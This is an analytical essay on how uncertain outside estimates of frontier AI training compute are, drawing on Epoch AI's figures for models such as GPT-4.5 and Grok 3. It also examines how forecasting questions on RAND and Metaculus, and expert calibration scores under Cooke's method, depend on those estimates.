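Where developers disclose nothing, the remaining check is to compare Epoch AI's figures with other outsiders' estimates. For Grok 3, a rival estimate that circulated online in early 2025 was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, against Epoch AI's 4.6 × 10^26. The rival calculation assumed that xAI used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

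The figures differ by a factor of 1.5, which a slightly longer run and higher utilization could explain. The gap may also come from different readings of xAI's remarks. Besides the tenfold increase over Grok 2, Musk reportedly mentioned a 15-fold increase, which matches the ratio between Epoch AI's two estimates. The rival estimator suspected that the 15-fold figure referred to the number of chips.

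Epoch AI combined benchmark imputation with hardware details to estimate that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The same rival estimator put it at 8 × 10^25, 1.6 times as much. Reports of how many of Google's TPU v4 chips trained the model range from about 57,000 to 77,000. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, those counts give 5.4 × 10^25 and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference in reported chip counts could therefore account for more than half of the gap between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

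The long-term trend doesn't show which estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is better. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 and got 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of December 2023 if compute grew fourfold a year, and 8 × 10^25 if it grew fivefold. Both estimates fall within that range. Epoch AI called its own estimate the "actual amount" of compute and treated its closeness to the extrapolation as evidence for the growth rates, so the growth rates can't also serve as independent evidence for the estimate.

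Estimators disagree far more about GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues used a figure 62 times Epoch AI's, so whatever the true number is, at least one estimate must be wrong by a factor of 7.9 or more.

The closer agreement on Grok 3 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the estimators shared sources. Both Grok 3 estimates rely on xAI's public remarks and the size of the same cluster. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the other estimator took the lower chip count from Epoch AI's own notes, which quoted an analyst firm.

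Comparing two estimates can't reveal an error in an input they share, because the error moves both estimates together. Suppose two estimators use the same leaked chip count, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.25 orders of magnitude. Each then guesses the other inputs independently, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude. Their estimates will be within a factor of 1.7 of each other 90% of the time. But for a 90% chance of including the true figure, each estimate would need an interval extending a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

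People who reuse the data may not see any measure of its uncertainty. Epoch AI marks Speculative models on its own graph with a small question mark. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* presents figures from the same database with only the general caution "albeit with some uncertainty". An organiser who takes a reference value from there would have to check Epoch AI's database to find out whether the stated interval is a factor of 3 or 31.

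## How published estimates change

An organiser who copies a model's compute estimate from Epoch AI's database today may find a different one there next year. Unless the model was still in training, its true compute will be the same. The estimate may have changed because of new information, a different method, a new definition or a corrected mistake.

### Later disclosures, corrections and definitions

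Published estimates for well-documented models tend to change little. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012, estimates training compute for five models both by counting operations and from the chips used and the training time. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first method gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second gave 5.0 × 10^17, a difference of 7%.

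The largest difference was for Neural Architecture Search. Counting operations gave 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI then calculated 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 40% more, using a later paper's figures of 800 chips running for 28 days. Even this difference is well within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI was aiming for.

OpenAI also corrected the text of the analysis. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an early version, in which compute doubled every 3.5 months, compared with every 18 months under Moore's law. In the later version, the two periods are 3.4 months and two years, so the growth that Moore's law would have produced since 2012 falls from 12-fold to 7-fold. The later version still carries the original date of 16 May 2018, so a citation that gives only the date doesn't identify the version.

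A new definition can change what an entry means without changing its number. In June 2024, for example, Epoch AI gave its confidence labels numerical intervals.

### GPT-4.5

Changes can be much larger for closed models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute, and Epoch AI has since published several figures that imply very different totals. The table below converts the cost and chip figures into FLOP, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization at 16-bit precision.

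| Epoch AI publication | Published figure | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| List of models above 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Article on GPT-5, main text (September 2025) | About $202 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Article on GPT-5, footnote | Slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million | Slightly less than 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Study of OpenAI's spending (2025) | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 |

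The $202 million was probably a round number for illustration. Epoch AI used it to explain how new post-training methods save money, and gave the higher cost in a footnote to the same sentence.

The spending study's figure comes from a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI based the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It thinks training probably ran from May to September 2024. It gave no FLOP total because it knew more about the cluster and the training time than about the compute. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of its ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the figure on the list, and a cost of about $370 million. At the same price and utilization, the compute on the list would have cost $90 million.

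The hardware figure is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI treats its ranges for chips and training time as 10th to 90th percentiles. If the usual 30% to 50% range for utilization is also a 10th to 90th percentile range, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the chance that the true figure is as low as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is about 0.2%. That probability is too low, because the reports about the cluster could be wrong, but it shows how strongly the two estimates disagree.

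Benchmark imputation is also likely to underestimate the compute of a model that performs badly for the amount it used, and GPT-4.5 may be such a model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. A factor of four is a large error for the method, but Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute produced a slightly larger one.

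The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5* offers weaker support for the higher figure. It cites estimates that GPT-4.5 had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, or ten times its compute. Interconnects warned that these estimates had large error bars and didn't come from leaks. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have reconciled its figures. Denain and Wu used the result of the spending study again in March 2026, while the list still has the lower number. The choice between them affects how many models are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the hardware figure would add GPT-4.5. Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that Grok 3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP, but that is consistent with either figure because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 slightly later.

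### Why a ranking can be more certain than the numbers

In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI wrote that the exact numbers were uncertain but that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. Both can be true if the gap between two models is large compared with the errors. For independent lognormal errors:

Chance that A used more than B = Φ(log10(A ÷ B) ÷ √(σA² + σB²))

Here A and B are the two estimates, σA and σB are their standard deviations in orders of magnitude, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3, about the same as for a Confident entry. With the hardware estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and the circulating estimate of 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5, the chance that GPT-4.5 used more compute is 95%. With the listed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, the chance is 60%. "Very likely" therefore fits the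 hardware estimate much better than the listed figure.

Rankings are also more reliable when two estimates share an error. If an analyst assumes the same utilization for two similar runs and guesses too high, both totals are too high, but the error doesn't change their ratio. When the estimates for two models differ by a factor of two, again with standard deviations of 0.3, the ranking has a 76% chance of being right if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the chance rises to 94%, even though neither total is any more certain.

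Sometimes there is also evidence about which model used more compute. Epoch AI argued that new post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and that competition left OpenAI too little time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore probably used them on a smaller model. This argument doesn't need a FLOP figure for either model, but it is circumstantial, since it explains why OpenAI would have used less compute for GPT-5 without directly showing that it did.

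### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but has not released it. Epoch AI lists the model's training compute as 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from its parameter count and dataset size. Epoch labels the estimate "High-precision" but also calls it preliminary, because Meta was still training the model.

The label fits the inputs but gives little information about how the run ended. If Meta had stopped halfway through the data, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A second full pass through the data would bring it to 1.04 × 10^26. Developers often publish final training details when they release a model, so if Meta never releases Behemoth, the preliminary figure may never be replaced.

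Epoch AI may already have raised its estimate for Behemoth. In September 2025, it wrote that Behemoth had used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Three times Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 21% above the number on the list. Epoch AI gave no new total, so the difference could also be loose rounding.

### Inflection-2.5 and other linked estimates

Some entries depend on others. For Inflection-2.5, Epoch AI in effect takes 40% of its GPT-4 estimate but goes no lower than the figure Inflection reported for Inflection-2:

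Inflection-2.5 = 0.4 × GPT-4 or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever is larger

A change to the GPT-4 estimate therefore affects the Inflection-2.5 estimate only if it raises GPT-4 above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, Inflection-2.5 stays at 1.0 × 10^25, exactly on the AI Act's threshold. If Epoch AI raised GPT-4 to 3.2 × 10^25, the result with 50% utilization, Inflection-2.5 would rise to 1.3 × 10^25, clearly above the threshold.

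Other estimates are linked less mechanically. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is based partly on a comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. If GPT-4.5 is put at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, one of those two models is below the middle of the range and the other is above it. If GPT-4.5 is put at 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, both are above the top of the range, and the comparison suggests a higher figure for Opus 4.

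Seven figures on the list are imputed from benchmark scores, so an error in the compute figure for one model used to fit the curves could shift several of them at once. Epoch AI hasn't said whether it recalculates entries when it changes an estimate they rely on.

### Growth trends

Estimates of how fast training compute is growing have also changed, even where the figures for individual models barely moved. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time equals growth of about 11.5 times a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 notable models from 1952 to 2022, found a doubling time of 4 to 9 months since deep learning began around 2010. Its central estimate for September 2012 to February 2022 was 5.7 months, while an earlier version of the analysis, with data to mid-2021, gave 6.2 months.

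| Source | Models covered | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Largest training runs, 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 | 11.5 times |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) | Notable models, 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable and leading models | 5.2 to 6.0 | 4 to 5 times |
| Epoch AI (November 2026) | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 | 5 times |

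The doubling times in the first two rows produce very different forecasts. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000 times if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about 1,500 times if it doubles every 5.7 months.

Most of that gap came from later models. When the 2022 researchers applied their own methods and data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. OpenAI's period ended just after DeepMind had trained two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the 2022 data, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master. No model used more than AlphaGo Zero for almost four years. Having such large models at the end of the period made the trend line steep, and adding later models made it flatter.

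The estimated growth rate also depends on which models the trend includes. For 2012 to 2017, the 2022 researchers found a doubling time of 3.7 months across all 31 models in their data. When they treated seven very large models as a separate trend, the doubling time for the other 24 was 4.5 months, although no individual model's estimate had changed.

Trend estimates have been steadier since 2022, at between 4 and 5 times a year. The current figure covers only leading language models, while earlier analyses covered broader groups, so the difference doesn't show that growth has sped up. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the current figure is 4 to 6 times a year, which includes the older rates. But raising the rate from 4 to 5 times a year almost doubles projected growth over three years, from 64 times to 125 times.

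### Finding earlier versions

Nobody appears to have counted how often Epoch AI's estimates for leading models change by more than a factor of two. Two of its estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by that much, but one case chosen because its estimates disagree can't establish the rate. Epoch AI's changelog has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, which cover documentation, definitions and how the data is displayed. None of them records a change to a particular model's compute.

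Counting changes requires dated copies of the database, and at least one is public. DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has a copy last updated on 19 March 2026, with a separate file for frontier models. Anyone could compare that file with a current download and count the compute figures that have changed by more than a factor of two. This would miss changes made before the copy was updated and any that Epoch AI later reversed.

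The copy has fields for the estimation method, lower and upper bounds on compute, and notes on how staff reached the estimate. These could show why a figure changed. The frontier file also records when someone last modified each entry, but not which field they edited or what it contained before. DataHub says the full file has about 21,000 entries, far more than the 3,700 models Epoch AI reports. DataHub may be counting lines of text, since long notes can run over several lines, so anyone using the file would need to check how it separates models.

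DataHub's links are permanent, but the files behind them can change when the site updates its copy. An organiser who sets a snapshot date should therefore save the file itself, which Epoch AI's licence allows.

Until someone makes the comparison, the confidence labels are a rough guide to how much estimates will change. If the labels and the lognormal assumption are right, exact disclosures would change about 30% of the estimates labeled Confident, and most of those labeled Likely or Speculative, by more than a factor of two. Ordinary revisions should usually be smaller, because a new leak or a better method removes only part of the uncertainty.

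## Forecasting questions settled by compute estimates

Forecasting platforms have hosted questions about training compute for years. On these websites, people give probabilities for future events or quantities, and the organisers later settle each question and score the forecasts. The organisers have to write the rules for settling a question before anyone knows the answer. With training compute, they also have to allow for the possibility that no outsider ever learns the answer.

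### The 10^27 FLOP question

In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting program at the research organisation RAND, asked whether a developer would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. It took separate forecasts for US developers and for all others. When the question opened on 17 September 2025, the highest estimate was Epoch AI's 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, half the threshold.

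A direct statement from the developer would settle the question. Without one, the administrators would use Epoch AI's estimate, and if Epoch AI hadn't published it yet, they would wait for it. They would turn to experts or other research organisations only if Epoch AI stopped producing estimates. The model also had to be published before June 2027, so a model trained but kept private wouldn't count.

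RAND had a good rule for handling the delay between a model's release and its compute estimate. If a model qualified, RAND would settle the question as of the model's publication date and ignore later forecasts. Otherwise, people could have waited for a very large model to come out, read speculation about its size, and raised their forecasts before Epoch AI published its estimate.

The rules didn't specify which stages of training counted. Suppose a developer said pre-training took 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated 1.2 × 10^27 including reinforcement learning. Developer statements took precedence, so the answer would presumably have been no, even if both figures were correct.

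RAND also chose to ignore Epoch AI's confidence labels. The labels matter little for estimates close to the threshold. With lognormal errors, a model listed at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP has a 56% chance of having actually passed 10^27 if its entry is Confident and 52% if it is Speculative. The labels matter more for estimates further from the threshold. At 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the chances are 95% and 70%, so a Speculative entry would give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

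### Whether Grok 4 had already passed the line

RAND would void the question if new information or a new estimate showed that a model published before the opening date had used at least 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 was the obvious candidate. Its true compute would have to be at least twice the estimate, and log10(2) is 0.301, so:

Chance that Grok 4 had passed 10^27 = 1 − Φ(0.301 ÷ σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation that corresponds to the entry's confidence label.

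| Label | σ (orders of magnitude) | Chance that Grok 4 had passed 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 15% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 31% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 37% |

The clause covered every earlier model, including Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI scaled its Grok 4 estimate up from Grok 3, so the errors in the two estimates are far from independent. The chance that at least one of the two models had passed the threshold is therefore closer to the 15% for Grok 4 alone than to the 25% it would be if both entries were rated Confident and their errors were independent.

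The two higher figures in the table are probably too high. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 10^27 FLOP would take about 700 million H100-hours, nearly three times the 246 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. With 8-bit numbers, 246 million hours would be enough only if utilization reached 57%.

RAND was also less likely to void the question than any of these figures suggests, because someone would have had to discover and report that the threshold had been passed. xAI might have passed it without ever disclosing that, and the question would have stayed open.

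Voiding a question is fair because nobody loses points over an event that had already happened. But it would also have denied credit to a forecaster who correctly thought Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 was too low.

### What happened to the question

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that in mid-December 2025 the crowd gave an 81% chance that a US developer would reach 10^27 FLOP in time and a 55% chance that a developer elsewhere would. The 81% figure looks cautious given the trend. At the trend rate of fivefold growth a year, compute for the largest model would have doubled by about that same month, five months after Grok 4's release.

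No published estimate appears to have reached 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either no model has used that much compute, or one has and nobody has estimated it. The rules included no way to determine which, and required the administrators to wait for Epoch AI without setting a deadline. The fallback to other experts didn't apply because Epoch AI still produces estimates, though not for the closed models most likely to qualify.

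RAND has since ended its Forecasting Initiative, which is now a read-only archive. The initiative scored 298 of the 409 questions it published. The forecasts on the 10^27 question were never scored unless RAND settled it early, which would have required a qualifying model or a reason to void the question. An organiser who plans to score experts on a 20-month question should consider whether the organisation running it will last that long.

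### Maximum compute on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has settled some questions about compute with numerical answers. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) collects forecasts for several dates. It opened in January 2021 and closed to new forecasts in March 2025, and Metaculus expects to settle the last one at the end of 2030.

A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Metaculus settled two of the dates at 321,000 and 31,700 petaFLOPS-days:

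321,000 × (8.64 × 10^19) = 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

31,700 × (8.64 × 10^19) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller figure still looks about right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, the largest language model Google had described by mid-2022. Google published PaLM's parameter and token counts.

The larger figure is harder to match with current estimates. It lies between Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 243,000 petaFLOPS-days) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25, or 579,000). Today's estimates would lower the answer by about a quarter for a date between the two models' announcements in March and December 2023, and raise it by 80% for a date shortly after Gemini's announcement. Metaculus gave the answer to three digits, though outsiders don't know the first digit with confidence.

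For one of the dates, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 7,700 to 37,300 petaFLOPS-days, with a median of 17,000. An earlier copy of the Metaculus page lists the result as 13,500, well inside that range. A later copy lists 321,000 beside the same forecast, which is 19 times the median. Yet the crowd's score is 26.7 on both copies, and a positive score would be very hard to get with a miss that large. The later copy probably pairs one date's result with another date's forecast. Researchers who use old questions to study forecasters' accuracy should check for such mismatches.

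Under the lognormal assumption, that forecast has a standard deviation of 0.51 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.61 for an estimate that Epoch AI labels Likely. If a Likely estimate settled such a question, errors in the answer would affect scores about as much as errors in the forecasts.

The problem is smaller for distant dates, because forecasters are much less certain about them. For a date still open when the group closed, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 7.02 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, or 6.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The forecast's standard deviation is about 1.6 orders of magnitude, nearly twice that of a Speculative entry. Even a poor estimate could distinguish forecasters at opposite ends of that range. Grok 4, at 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days, was already close to the low end in 2025.

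Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) covers nearly the same subject, but the word "estimated" means that forecasters predict the highest published estimate, which anyone can look up, rather than the compute itself. An error in the estimate therefore can't make the answer wrong, but a good score partly reflects how well a forecaster predicts what estimators will publish.

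For one year in that group, the middle half of the Metaculus crowd's forecasts ran from 1.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27 orders of magnitude, slightly less than the error in a Confident estimate. A forecast that narrow is reasonable for a published number but would be overconfident for the true compute of a closed model.

### The costliest training run

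In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, forecasters predict the cost for each of several years. Metaculus has settled one year at $178 million. The crowd's forecast did well, since that answer fell within its middle half, which ran from $60 million to $214 million with a median of $127.7 million.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumed price of a chip-hour. The leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 imply about 57 million A100-hours (25,000 chips for 95 days). That run would cost $60 million at $1.05 an hour, which is the crowd's 25th percentile, and $178 million at $3.12 an hour. A developer that owns its chips could pay a very different price for the same run than one that rents them for a few months, so a cost question needs a pricing rule as well as a compute estimate.

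The scale on this question also stopped at $1 billion. For the last year shown, the crowd's median and upper quartile were at or near that limit. A forecaster who expected a $3 billion run could put probability above the limit but could not distinguish $3 billion from $30 billion.

### Two questions that ended without an answer

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a model to pass before 2026. It opened in February 2024 and drew 32 forecasters, who together gave a 90% chance of yes. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, cancelling it without scoring anyone.

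This may be because, on the same day, President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without that order, no official had a clear reason to make the finding that the question required.

A month later, xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate implies about a 77% chance that the model passed the threshold if the entry is Speculative, and 99% if it is Confident. If Metaculus had relied on Epoch AI instead of the government, the answer would have been yes and the 32 forecasters would have received scores. They were probably right about the technology, but the question also depended on the government continuing to collect the information.

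The other question depended on one person's opinion. In Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting*, 23 people predicted what someone called Buck would say, after studying the matter, about the compute used in the largest training run before 2030. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. With a judge's opinion as the answer, nobody has to wait until 2030 and no developer has to disclose anything. But the question can't be settled until the judge gives a clear forecast in the right form, and no other source can replace that forecast.

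### The 2022 tournament's question on spending

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and 89 experts. One question asked how much a developer would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

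*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, gives medians for 2024 of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. The expert group included people from outside AI because few AI specialists answered this question.

Among the forecasters who favoured low numbers, one team noted that spending on the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while the old trend would have required an experiment costing $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021. A third expected a shortage of training data to limit models, and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Those who favoured higher numbers cited competition between rich companies and the profits that AI might bring.

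All the forecasters had to submit their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, less than five months before OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2023, Epoch AI used an estimate of GPT-4's training cost to put the cost of that year's largest reasonable training run at $60 million.

The two groups' accuracy depends on which later figure is used as the answer. The table below compares their medians with three possible answers. The last is the cost of GPT-4.5 at the midpoint of Epoch AI's hardware ranges. OpenAI probably trained that model in 2024 but released it in February 2025, so whether it counts depends on how the rules date an experiment.

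| Candidate answer | Superforecasters ($35 million) | Experts ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million, Epoch AI's figure for 2023 | 1.7 times too low | Exactly right |
| $178 million, the answer Metaculus used for one year | 5.1 times too low | 3.0 times too low |
| $370 million, midpoint for GPT-4.5 | 10.6 times too low | 6.2 times too low |

The experts' median was closer than the superforecasters' in every row, so this ranking holds even if the answer is far off. But an error that large would change how accurate the experts themselves appear, because their median was either exactly right or too low by a factor of six, depending on the row. The first row is the least suitable for a question about 2024, because it uses a figure for 2023.

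Under the tournament's rules, a panel of experts would settle the question if no authoritative source existed. A panel can weigh several estimates and decide which training runs count. But it will tend to draw on the same published estimates, so it can resolve an ambiguity in the question more easily than it can correct an error in the data.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had answers for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its summary of the accuracy report, doesn't mention spending on compute or any source that could have settled the question about it. The four AI results it discusses are scores on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 38 questions also included "other AI progress indicators", so the spending question may be among them.

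On the four results the institute does discuss, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and most of the candidate answers for spending suggest they underestimated that too. But people can look up a benchmark score or a medal, so the institute could report how far off those forecasts were without choosing among answers that differ by a factor of six, as it would have to for spending.

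### What newer surveys ask instead

Recent surveys of AI forecasters seem to focus on quantities that someone publishes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes the survey wave from late 2025. Its highlights cover benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not the compute used in any training run.

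In the closest question, experts forecast the total power capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which the institute defines as those with at least 100 megawatts. The starting point was the International Energy Agency's estimate of 36 gigawatts for 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, within the agency's projected range of 62 to 108. The agency's figure is also an outside estimate, but it covers a whole industry, so one secretive developer can distort it only slightly.

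A published figure can quickly start to settle a forecast. In the same wave, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the institute said the eventual answer would be at least that high.

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, runs a yearly forecasting survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of the 2025 survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the other half covered real-world effects.

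One question in AI Digest's 2026 survey depends on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines models' benchmark scores into one number, rather than on its compute estimates. The rules appear in a matching question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, titled *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The answer will be the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI changes its method or rescales the index, the official year-end scores still apply. But if the scores come to mean something different, the person settling the question may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

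That wording would work well for questions about compute. It specifies the publisher, the date and what happens after a revision, none of which requires knowing the true value. The last provision leaves a lot to one person's judgement, but forecasters know about it in advance.

### Which rules worked

The questions that were settled had a source that was still publishing numbers when they came due. Those that depended on one official finding or one person's opinion couldn't be settled when that never came. RAND's ranking of sources was a better design, because either a developer's statement or an estimate from Epoch AI would have been enough. But RAND's fallback of asking experts applied only if Epoch AI stopped publishing estimates altogether, and it was more likely that an estimate for one important model would be missing. A deadline would have fixed this by letting the administrators ask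 the experts if, for example, neither source had a figure six months after a model's release.

Threshold questions are easier to settle than questions that ask for a number. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, which is enough to answer no for that model even without a total. But thresholds work badly when they are close to existing estimates. RAND set its threshold at only twice the estimate for Grok 4, so an ordinary error in that estimate could have voided the question. With a threshold of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate, the chance that Grok 4 had already passed it would have been about 0.03% for a Confident entry and 5% for a Likely one.

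None of these rules made the answers more accurate. Metaculus could settle the question for a given date at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days without knowing whether the true figure was half or twice that, and it scored forecasts as if the number were exact.

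## Scoring experts against compute estimates

An error in a reference value can make a good expert look overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3 either way from the median, and these contain the true compute 90% of the time. The organiser doesn't know the true compute and checks the intervals against Epoch AI's entries instead.

The gap between the expert's median and the entry now has two sources: the expert's error and Epoch AI's. If the errors are independent and lognormal, their variances add:

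Share of intervals that contain the entry = 2Φ(log10(3) ÷ √(σE² + σR²)) − 1

Here σE is the standard deviation of the expert's error, 0.290 orders of magnitude, and σR is that of the reference value. A Likely entry has a 90% interval of a factor of 10 either way, so its σR is 0.608. The combined standard deviation is √(0.290² + 0.608²) = 0.674. The expert's intervals extend log10(3) = 0.477 either way, so they contain the entry 52% of the time. They contain Confident entries 76% of the time and Speculative ones 38%.

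These figures change if the expert and Epoch AI used the same evidence. If both relied on one leaked chip count, their errors might correlate at 0.8. For a Confident entry, the expert's intervals would then contain the reference value 99% of the time. An equally accurate expert who had not read the leak could have a hit rate of 76%.

### What happens to Cooke's score

Cooke's calibration score compares the shares of reference values that fall in an expert's four bins (s) with the shares that the expert's quantiles imply (p), which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. TU Delft's *Computing calibration scores*, a page from a university course, gives the formula:

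I = s1 ln(s1 ÷ p1) + s2 ln(s2 ÷ p2) + s3 ln(s3 ÷ p3) + s4 ln(s4 ÷ p4)

Calibration score = 1 − F(2 × m × I)

Here m is the number of questions and F is the chi-squared cumulative distribution function with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert's results would fit the stated quantiles at least this badly by chance.

With ten Likely entries, the expert in the example can expect about 2.4, 2.6, 2.6 and 2.4 of them in the four bins. Suppose they fall 2, 3, 2 and 3:

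I = 0.2 ln(4) + 0.3 ln(0.667) + 0.2 ln(0.444) + 0.3 ln(6) = 0.531

The test statistic is then 2 × 10 × 0.531 = 10.6, which gives a calibration score of 0.014. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) says that analysts often treat 0.05 as the minimum for good calibration. A cut-off at 0.05 would give this expert no weight in the panel's answers.

With better luck, the expert's ten entries could have fallen 2, 3, 3 and 2, for a score of 0.10, well above the cut-off. The table below gives the chance that a well-calibrated expert scores below 0.05, calculated from every possible result for ten questions, weighted by its probability. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across questions.

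| Reference values | Share of 90% intervals that contain them | Chance of scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 3% |
| Error one-third of the expert's | 88% | 4% |
| Confident | 76% | 19% |
| Likely | 52% | 71% |
| Speculative | 38% | 92% |

The 3% in the first row is close to the 2.9% that *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found by simulating well-calibrated experts who answered ten unrelated questions. Both figures are below 5% because the chi-squared distribution fits poorly with so few questions, as Hanea and Nane also warn. An exact calculation would give the expert with 2, 3, 2 and 3 a score of 0.010 instead of 0.014.

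Studies using Cooke's method typically score experts on ten questions. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) reports that 21 of 49 such studies used exactly ten, and that experts answered between 7 and 21 questions. Critics consider this too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 scoring questions if there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day.

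Using more questions reduces the role of luck but makes errors in the reference values more damaging. If 20 Likely entries fell evenly across the bins, five in each, the expert's score would be about 0.0001. The test would correctly detect that the entries don't match the expert's quantiles, but it can't show whether the expert or the database is at fault.

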